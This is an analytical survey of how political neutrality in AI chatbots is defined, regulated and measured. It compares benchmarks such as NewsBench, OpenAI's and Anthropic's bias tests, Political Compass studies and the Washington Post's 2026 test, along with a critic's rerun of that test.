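| Definition | 2020 election | Tariffs | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
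| No stance | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Equal space | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Weight by evidence | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Even-handedness | Passes if the chatbot is as direct about who won in 2016 | Passes if it answers the same way about Biden's tariffs and Trump's | Passes if it would argue either side equally well on request |
| Perceived fairness | Fails if many Republicans believe that Trump won | Depends on the panel | Fails if one side thinks the question has only one decent answer |

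All three answers are reasonable, but a strict ban on taking a stance would rule out two of them. The ban could still allow naming the winner of an election if that doesn't count as a political stance, but someone would first have to decide which questions are factual, and the parties often disagree about that.

Weighting by evidence works best here, but it helps little with abortion. Evidence can show how a ban affects women's health or the number of abortions, but not how to weigh the life of a fetus against a woman's control over her body, so the chatbot needs another rule for that part. Even-handedness, for its part, doesn't guarantee accuracy. A chatbot could be even-handed by denying the results of both the 2016 and the 2020 elections, and it would be wrong about both.

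For NewsBench, Wilde and colleagues sort prompts by type and define neutrality differently for each. A chatbot should carry out a directed request faithfully, correct the premise of a loaded question without overcorrecting, and balance its answer to a question about values. Experts who applied these rules to the same answers agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.72, compared with 0.39 when they checked facts. The rules are therefore clear enough to apply consistently, but this agreement doesn't show that they are the right rules. The researchers accept that reasonable people could draw the lines elsewhere, and Forum AI keeps the full decision procedure private.

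### The argument that full neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every way of handling a political topic favours some view. Neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance, a moderate position is still a position, and silence helps whichever side is already stronger.
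2. Nobody can confirm that an action was neutral. Its consequences are uncertain, and outsiders can't observe the intention behind it.
3. Developers can't currently build a neutral model. The training text and the people who rate answers bring biases with them, and because answers vary at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.
4. Neutrality comes in degrees, as the philosopher Joseph Raz argued, so developers can still approximate it.

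The argument depends mostly on its first step. The second shows at most that nobody could verify neutrality, and something can exist even if nobody can verify it. The third describes the current state of the technology.

The best reply to the first step, which Fisher and colleagues mention, is that it sets too high a standard. A rule can be neutral in its justification if the reasons for it don't assume that one way of life is better than another. "On questions of value, set out each side and let the user decide" is such a rule. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion can both accept the reason for it, even if the answers end up helping one side more. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that the philosopher John Rawls made a related distinction between neutral aims and neutral effects, and considered neutral effects impossible. The point that silence helps the stronger side concerns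 effects, so it doesn't refute neutrality of aim or justification.

The reply still depends on people valuing tolerance. Someone who believes abortion is murder may object that treating it as an open question concedes too much. But a chatbot that is neutral only among people who accept tolerance would do most of what users and governments ask for, so "impossible" is a misleading summary of the argument.

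Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations:

| Technique | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives related information instead | The user may be confused or frustrated |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | It labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still sway the user |
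| Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone in the same way | It can't adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | It matches the user's own leaning | It may reinforce what the user already believes |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | The biases remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Users have to know the leanings and compare answers |

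"Approximation" suggests that all eight lie at various distances from one target, but some pull in opposite directions. Uniform neutrality requires

M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L),

where M(x|K) is the system's answer to prompt x when it has information K about the user, and L is different information. Reflective neutrality requires the answers to differ. When ChatGPT's memory moved its answers slightly towards each user's party in the Princeton audit, that was a small failure of the first and a small success for the second. An auditor has to choose one before calling a chatbot more or less neutral.

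Fisher and colleagues also decided which technique was appropriate for each kind of question, then tested which techniques models used. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, as the researchers wanted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same in 68.8% of its answers about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, where the researchers wanted a direct answer. That counted against Claude, although some libertarians reject one of those rights, the right to social security. The researchers had to make a political judgement about which questions were settled before they could measure neutrality. Companies have since replaced these models.

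### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

A company that wants to reduce bias needs a definition it can score. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company names five faults:

| Fault | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms, beyond disagreeing about facts |
| User escalation | Mirrors and amplifies the political stance in the prompt |
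| Personal political expression | Presents political opinions as its own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasises one side where several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for only one |
| Political refusals | Declines a political question without a valid reason |

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers. Bias was rare on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

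Two of the faults concern how a chatbot treats the person asking. A test of the chatbot's opinions would miss these faults, because a chatbot can, for example, insult a conservative user without stating any view on immigration.

The list has gaps, though. If a chatbot replied that some people say Biden won in 2020 and others say Trump did, it would arguably avoid all five faults, since it would not insult the user, amplify a stance, give an opinion, favour a side or refuse. The list therefore misses false balance, unless the grader reads "legitimate" strictly. A false statement in a calm tone could also pass, so accuracy needs a separate test.

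OpenAI also left web search and the choice of sources out of its test, although search supplies many of the facts in answers about current news. The test would therefore not reproduce the invented Franklin example, in which a chatbot relied on a partisan site and omitted Dana Reed's reason for voting against a bill.

OpenAI derived the five faults from its own models' answers, so the list may omit kinds of bias that those models rarely showed or that its staff didn't notice. Wilde and colleagues call this approach circular. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* adds that OpenAI gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test. OpenAI also didn't report asking people of both parties whether they found the answers fair.

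OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. But most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a hundred is political, the rate among political answers could be as high as 1%.

### What the US government requires

The US government has put a definition of neutrality into its purchasing rules. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means not taking a party's side or slanting answers towards an ideological dogma. The order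 gives DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of such a dogma.

The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. A vendor can therefore meet part of the requirement through disclosure, for example by showing the agency its system prompt. The order is less clear about a model that leans to one side unintentionally because of its training text. It broadly requires models to be neutral, but its specific ban covers only intentional bias.

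*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They can also choose to ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it. National security systems are exempt, but the guidance encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own guidance in support of both principles.

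The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, had more trouble writing the principles into contracts. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares its first two drafts. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model complied. The June draft required them to ensure compliance and allowed the government to run tests without disclosing them in advance. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

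The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend their use at any time. The wording has moved from neutrality towards accuracy, which is easier to check, but the government can still decide what counts as ideological when it tests models.

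Supporters of the order argue that the government should not pay for models with a left-wing slant. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," Trump said at the signing, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in images, and another whose answer put avoiding misgendering above stopping a nuclear apocalypse. These examples justify complaints about those models, but they are weak evidence about how chatbots answer ordinary questions on news and elections.

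The Brookings researchers agree that chatbots have tended to lean liberal, but they object that the order presents conservative values as neutrality. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological. How common unconscious bias is and what effects it has are partly empirical questions. A model would be taking a side if it left the concept out of every answer or treated every claim about it as proven. The list appears in the order's statement of purpose, not in its two principles, so it is unclear how far the list binds vendors.

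Other critics think the rules are too weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) points out that vendors can evaluate their own models and that agencies have to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, belongs to a coalition that told the budget office that the government's use of Grok breaks the order. The coalition cited Grok's claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and its apparent scepticism about the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The government was still using Grok widely when Hickok wrote in March 2026. A neutrality rule would itself be partisan if the government applied it only to models it disliked.

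### False balance and opinions stated as fact

Accuracy and balance conflict when a political side disputes a well-established fact. If a chatbot gives equal space to the claims that Biden won the 2020 election and that Trump won it, each sentence may accurately report what someone believes, but the reader learns less than if the chatbot had said only that Biden won. Fisher and colleagues list this problem, called false balance, as a risk of presenting several views, because weak claims can gain credibility from appearing beside strong ones.

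Trying to equalize the number of corrections each party receives can also create false balance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot checks 100 statements by politicians from each of two parties, and 30 from the first party and 10 from the second are false. If the chatbot corrects every false statement, three-quarters of its corrections will go against the first party, and an auditor who only counts corrections will see a slant. To make the totals equal, the chatbot would have to leave 20 of the first party's false statements uncorrected or wrongly "correct" 20 of the second party's true ones. It is fairer to check whether the chatbot applies the same standard of evidence to both parties. Unequal totals don't prove that it does, since a biased fact-checker could also produce them.

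The opposite fault is to present a value judgement as a fact. "Tariffs usually raise the prices of the taxed goods" is a factual claim, but "Tariffs are bad policy because they raise prices" adds a judgement that lower prices matter more than, say, protecting an industry the country would need in a war. If two people could accept all the relevant facts and still disagree, the chatbot should explain what the disagreement is about and let the user decide.

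Brookings describes a case from July 2025, when a user of X asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the response idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". The fix changed which side Grok favoured, but both answers presented a contested judgement as fact.

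Some questions mix facts and values so closely that people dispute even the choice of words. A chatbot asked about abortion has to choose "fetus", "unborn child" or another term, and people on one side or the other will see the term as partisan. The chatbot can use both terms or the user's own, but no wording will satisfy everyone.

### Whether training for truth moves a model left

If one side's views fitted the facts better, a more truthful model might also appear more partisan. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for this link in reward models, which score answers during training so the language model learns to prefer the better ones.

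The researchers trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, making 12 combinations. The collections covered science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday facts. Each reward model scored 13,855 pairs of political statements on the same topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

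The training data contained very little politics (about 2% in one collection and under 1% in the others), and the researchers removed what they found. They also checked whether the models had picked up superficial wording patterns, such as more negatives in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model based only on short runs of words showed a similar lean on the everyday facts but no clear match on the other three collections, and the cause remained unknown.

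These results do not show that the truth leans left. Many political statements express values, which scientific facts cannot confirm. The reward models leaned strongly left on climate, energy and labour unions, but they preferred the right-leaning statements on taxes. GPT-3.5 wrote all the statement pairs and may have made one side sound more factual. The reward models were also very small by today's standards, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

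Later evidence doesn't show a simple link between accuracy and slant either. In NewsBench's May 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had by far the most answers without a false claim, but only 74.8% of its answers passed the neutrality test, compared with 82.2% for the much less accurate Claude Opus 4.7. If accuracy alone pushed models left, the least accurate ones should lean left the least. Grok 4.3 had the most answers with errors, and its non-neutral answers leaned mostly right, which fits that prediction. But Claude had almost as many answers with errors, and its non-neutral answers leaned heavily left. Four models are too few to settle the question, and NewsBench did not vary the training as Fulay and colleagues did.

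### Whether errors lean to one side

A chatbot's mistakes could also be politically slanted. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) examined what models add when they depart from a news article. It used 21,727 US political articles from 2012 to 2022 that experts had labelled left, centre or right. Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about each article, and then Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and GPT-4o mini answered it using only the article.

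A detection program compared each sentence of the answers with the article. Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as a hallucination if the article contradicted it or didn't support it. A second program labelled each hallucinated sentence as left or right. The main measure of drift is the share of hallucinations from left-leaning and right-leaning articles that were labelled left. The researchers expected this share to be 50% if there was no drift.

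| Model | Sentences hallucinated | Labelled left | Labelled left, right-leaning articles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| All four | – | 67.5% | 63.2% |

The models hallucinated about as often on right-leaning articles as on left-leaning ones, with gaps of less than two percentage points. Most of the hallucinations leaned left, whatever the article's politics. The published figures imply that about 70% of the hallucinations from left-leaning articles were labeled "left", compared with about 63% of those from right-leaning articles.

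Wang and colleagues suggest that the models guess when they are uncertain and fall back on patterns from their training. For the three models other than GPT-4o mini, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of each next word,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability the model gives to each possible word. Entropy is low when one word is almost certain and high when many are plausible. It averaged 0.64 in hallucinated sentences and 0.32 in the others, which supports the idea of guessing. Higher entropy also made a "left" label more likely for DeepSeek and Llama, but not for Mistral, so guessing doesn't fully explain the direction.

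The weak point is the labelling program. It was trained on whole articles, was only moderately accurate (an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 is perfect) and had no neutral option, so even "The vote took place on Tuesday" would have to count as left or right. Suppose 60% of the hallucinated sentences had no political content and the program labelled three-quarters of those left by default, while the other 40% split evenly between left and right. Then 65% of all the sentences would be labelled left without any political drift. Random labelling errors would pull the result towards 50%, as Wang and colleagues argue, but a consistent tendency to choose "left" would not. They acknowledge that they can't rule out that the program was more accurate for one side than the other.

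Running the program on sentences that the articles did support would give a better baseline than 50%. If the program also classified about 63% of the supported sentences from right-leaning articles as left, the apparent drift would be due to the labels.

An unsupported sentence isn't necessarily false, either. Some may have added correct background, as in the test of browser summaries. The results are therefore more about the slant of unsupported additions than of factual errors. All four models are also small or old, and current chatbots may behave differently. To find out whether current chatbots' errors lean left, an auditor could take the claims that fact-checkers marked false in a recent audit and ask people from both parties which side, if any, each one helps.

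## How political slant is measured

Slant has no natural unit, so each auditor has to choose what to ask a chatbot, who scores the answers and what the score means. Six instruments are in common use:

| Instrument | What the model receives | Who or what scores it | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Statements to agree or disagree with | A fixed formula | A position on a political map |
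| Public ratings | Ordinary policy questions | Members of the public | How slanted people find the answers |
| Paired prompts | Matching requests from opposite sides | Usually an AI judge | Whether both sides got equal treatment |
| Graded prompts | One topic in several wordings, from neutral to charged | An AI judge | The amount of bias, without its direction |
| Rules by question type | A mix of real and written prompts | An AI judge tuned to experts' verdicts | The share of neutral answers, and which way the rest lean |
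| Argument count | Policy questions | A reporter or an AI judge | The share of answers that argue for only one side |

The choice of method greatly affects the result. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 90% for even-handedness on a paired test, but by a newspaper's count, 80% of the model's answers contained only left-leaning arguments.

### Questionnaires

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". People respond to each statement on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A formula turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic left to right and the other for libertarian to authoritarian. Most large models score in the left-libertarian quarter.

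Many models don't naturally answer the Political Compass Test by picking one of its options. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the test to language models and found that ten had pressed the models to pick an option. The researchers then gave the test to ten models without any pressure. Three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the most compliant model didn't pick one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63 argued both sides and 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore often replaced a balanced answer with a verdict. Pressure, such as a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job, made some models comply and others stop answering.

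Small changes in wording also moved the scores. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each statement, its position moved by about three points, which is more than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the test website's 2020 placements. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording, so the direction of the result was more reliable than the distance from the centre. Companies have since replaced these models, but the problem with the method remains.

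A more thorough study, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, September 2026), used the test on eight open-weight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format. The larger models still leaned left-libertarian on average, but changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the scoring formula by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score, so each one counts heavily. Random answers have an average economic score of zero with a standard deviation of about two points, so a model that answered at random would land more than two points from the centre in nearly a third of runs. An auditor might mistake that for an opinion. A model that always picked the first option would score +4.36 on the authoritarian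 side, regardless of the statements' content.

Reversing the order of the options and averaging the results removes this second error, but it also makes a score near zero harder to interpret. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored close to the centre, and exactly half of its answers pointed in the left-libertarian direction, the share expected by chance. Its score probably reflects a weak response to the statements rather than centrist positions. The much larger Gemma 3 27B gave left-leaning answers to 71% of the economic statements. When the researchers told it to act as a centrist, its answers mostly became milder without changing direction. The share of "strongly" answers to those statements fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers still leaned left.

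Language can matter more when the question is about a dispute between countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 mostly international issues. When the countries involved spoke different languages, the models tended to favour the side whose language the prompt used. A likely reason is that Greek and Turkish texts about the Aegean islands argue for different sides, whereas a general statement about free markets isn't tied to any one country. The models nearly always took a side, but some prompts ended with two options in brackets, such as "[Turkey, Greece]", which invites a choice.

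*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the Political Compass test for very large experiments. The study involved millions of responses, and generating full written answers would have taken too much computing. The paper also cites earlier evidence that models lean the same way on different questionnaires. The test is reasonable for comparing models under identical conditions, but it is weak evidence about what users see, because few people ask a chatbot how strongly it agrees with a political statement.

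### Ratings by the public

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public decide what counts as slanted. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to Stanford's business school. People compared the answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) gives 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans, or about 18 each.

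Both Democrats and Republicans rated nearly all the models as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw a left lean in almost every model's answers. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

The strongest part of this evidence is that Democrats as well as Republicans saw a left lean. A centrist answer can look left-wing to Republicans who are far enough to the right, but Democrats would be more likely to miss a left lean than to imagine one.

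The main weakness of measuring perceived slant is that people can see an accurate answer as slanted. If an answer correctly reports a finding that one party dislikes, members of both parties may rate it as favouring the other party. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend using perceived slant as only one of several measures. They mostly chose topics that involve trade-offs between values, where the problem should matter less.

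When the researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent, people rated them as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). One sentence in a system prompt can therefore change the result, so any audit that runs without the system prompt users get may not measure the slant they see. Companies have since replaced the models in this study.

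### Paired prompts

A model fails a paired test if it writes three detailed paragraphs in favour of a Democratic health policy but only a few bullet points for a Republican one, regardless of how it would rate either policy.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. They include requests for essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

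| Model | Even-handedness score, November 2025 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Its own |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Its own |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Its own |

Anthropic regards the top four models as about equal. The test scored acknowledgment of opposing views and refusals separately, so a model can be even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays if the user asked for them. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than the other models, but in only 46% of its answers.

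The choice of grader made some difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do the task, while Claude marked such pairs as failures. The two graders disagreed most when grading Llama 4.

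Researchers at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety reran the test on newer models for *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. The 43-point gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 may reflect a real change in the model, but the rerun used GPT-5.5 as the grader and may have differed from the earlier test in other ways. Running both versions under the same conditions would show how much of the gap comes from the model.

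Phan and colleagues also built a harder test, in which they made the same request about two matching subjects, such as socialism and capitalism or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, instead of asking for both sides of one issue. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack on Islam" and offered a narrower critique instead. Either answer might seem reasonable on its own, and the difference is visible only when the two are compared.

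An AI judge gave each pair one of three scores for how similar the tone and framing were. GPT-5.5 averaged 38.0% on this measure, although it scored 90% on Anthropic's test. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 40.5%, and Grok 4.3 averaged 25.2%. The method's weakness is that the subjects in a pair are never exactly equivalent. Obama and Reagan had different records, so an honest critic would say different things about them, and the judge has to decide how much difference is fair.

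For a second score, "Helpfulness Consistency", the judge scores each answer separately and the researchers average the results, so it measures consistency less directly than its name implies. If an unhelpful answer scores 0, a partly helpful one 0.5 and a helpful one 1, a model that helps only the left averages 50%, the same as a model that partly helps both sides.

### OpenAI's prompts, from neutral to charged

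OpenAI's neutral prompt on immigration is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal version is a question about why "we" are funding "racist border militarization" while children die, and the charged conservative version includes the claim that the country "is being invaded".

The grader scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), using five kinds of bias that OpenAI had defined. Among older models, o3 averaged 0.138 and GPT-4o averaged 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. When the models showed bias, they most often gave political opinions as their own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's emotional language. They rarely refused to answer or dismissed the user's view.

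The 30% reduction is hard to interpret because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. If those answers averaged 0.05 (an invented figure), a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would cut the score by 30% but close more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and OpenAI's ideal.

An average score of 0.1 also doesn't show which side benefits, because an answer that amplifies a liberal user's anger can get the same score as one that amplifies a conservative's. OpenAI found that charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones, but some of the difference may come from what the prompts ask rather than from their politics. In the published immigration example, the liberal prompt accuses the government of racism, while the conservative one proposes using the military.

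### Which way NewsBench failures lean

In NewsBench, an AI judge built on Claude Opus 4.6 first decides whether an answer is neutral under the rules for that type of prompt. If the answer is not neutral, a second judge, built on GPT-5.4, labels it as left-leaning, right-leaning or without a clear lean.

Experts agreed more about whether an answer was neutral (an alpha of 0.72) than about which way a non-neutral answer leaned (0.65). The AI judges matched the experts' final verdicts on neutrality 86% of the time and on direction 78%.

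Wilde and colleagues publish a lean ratio for each model, which counts only failures with a clear lean and leaves out neutral answers. GPT-5.5's ratio of 15.5 to 1 toward the left therefore does not mean that nearly all its answers lean left. The last column below gives the largest share of all answers that could lean in the model's main direction, assuming that every failure had a clear lean.

| Model | Passed as neutral | Lean ratio among failures | Largest possible share leaning that way |
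|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 to 1 left | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 to 1 left | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 to 1 left | 23.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 to 1 right | 24.2% |

For GPT-5.5, 25.2% of answers failed. If every failed answer leaned left or right, at a ratio of 15.5 to 1, then 23.7% of all its answers would lean left. Claude's left-to-right ratio is three times Grok's, but Grok could well have given more slanted answers because it failed more often.

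A high ratio is also sensitive to small labelling errors. On the same assumption, GPT-5.5 gave about 742 left-leaning answers and 48 right-leaning ones. If the judge had labelled another 48 of the left-leaning answers (1.5% of all answers) as right-leaning, the ratio would have fallen from 15.5 to about 7. A judge that disagrees with experts on about a fifth of its labels could easily mislabel that many.

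Forum AI writes that the pattern "hardened" on prompts about elections. This is true of Claude, whose clear leans on those prompts were all to the left, and of Gemini, whose left-leaning share of clear leans rose from 83% overall to 90% on election prompts. But ChatGPT's left-leaning share fell from 94% to 92%, and Grok's right-leaning share fell from 81% to 76%.

A ratio can also fail to show that a model agrees with whoever is asking. NewsBench included the prompts "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Claude and Gemini passed both times, Grok took the right-wing position both times, and ChatGPT agreed with each statement. ChatGPT's two failures would cancel out in a ratio because they lean in opposite directions, but each user would still have received a slanted answer.

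### The Washington Post test

In June 2026, the Washington Post tested the models behind several chatbots with questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post used the API and, in a system prompt, told the models to limit answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and not to write in the first person or "give the essay a title".

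GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43.3% of its answers. Even Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

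These percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, so 80% means 24 answers. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 14 points, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek is only three questions. Schaul reports that the Post asked each question five times and found fairly stable results. Repeating the questions makes a fluke in a single answer less likely to matter, but it doesn't make up for the small number of questions.

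OpenAI and Google told the Post that they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. The objection is reasonable, since few people limit a chatbot to 30 words. But Gemini nearly always included both sides under the same limit, so the limit did not force any model to omit one. The test does show which arguments a model puts first when space is short.

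The Post's measure can also reward false balance. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and this counted as presenting both sides. A model that argued only against conquest counted as left-leaning, although most Republicans would probably agree with that position.

### What happened when a critic reran the test

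A critic of the Post's method reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing one feature at a time. With the Post's full system prompt, the results were similar to the newspaper's. They then changed as follows:

| Test conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
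| Rerun without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without "fringe" questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the rest of the system prompt had an even larger effect on GPT-5.5 than removing the word limit. The critic suspects the word "essay" is responsible, because essays often argue for one side, but the tests of individual sentences were too small to confirm this. If the companies tried to reproduce the Post's results without its system prompt, that could explain why they failed.

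The last row needs more caution because it reflects a change in the questions, not in how the models answered. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This sensibly removes the question about military conquest, but a view held by a quarter of Republicans also counts as fringe, and a different threshold might have given a different result.

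The filter had a large effect. The percentages fit 150 answers before filtering (30 questions asked five times) and 95 afterwards, which implies that it removed 11 questions. GPT-5.5's left-only answers fell from 51 to 15, so 36 of its 55 removed answers, or about 65%, were left-only. The filter removed all 14 of Claude's left-only answers. Reporting results for both the removed and the remaining questions would have been more informative, since readers may disagree about which ones are fringe.

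Claude's 0% is also less precise than 95 answers would suggest, because those answers came from only 19 questions. If each question counts once, finding no left-only answers is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, so the critic had two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescore the filtered answers for overall leaning, based on their evidence, framing and conclusion. The judges rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre but only 10.5% solidly left. Only 15.8% of GPT-5.5's answers left out the right-leaning arguments altogether. For Claude Opus 4.8, the judges rated 15.8% of answers somewhat left and 81.1% balanced.

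The simple labels are more reliable than these ratings. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, but those were for 30-word answers, which are easy to classify. The two judges disagreed more about longer answers, mainly because Claude Fable 5 counted a brief mention of right-leaning ideas as covering both sides. Overall leaning is even harder to judge. The critic checked a random sample by hand, but was not neutral, having already criticised the Post's test. Each judge also graded a model from its own company, although having the judges check each other should have reduced any favouritism.

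The rerun doesn't show exactly what ChatGPT users see either, because it didn't use the app. GPT-5.5's rate of one-sided answers to the original questions is probably closer to 34.0% than to 80%, but only a test in the app could confirm this.

### How far AI judges agree about slant

AI judges can rate the same text very differently. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four models to rate 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. Each pair had one article from Wikipedia and one from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok.

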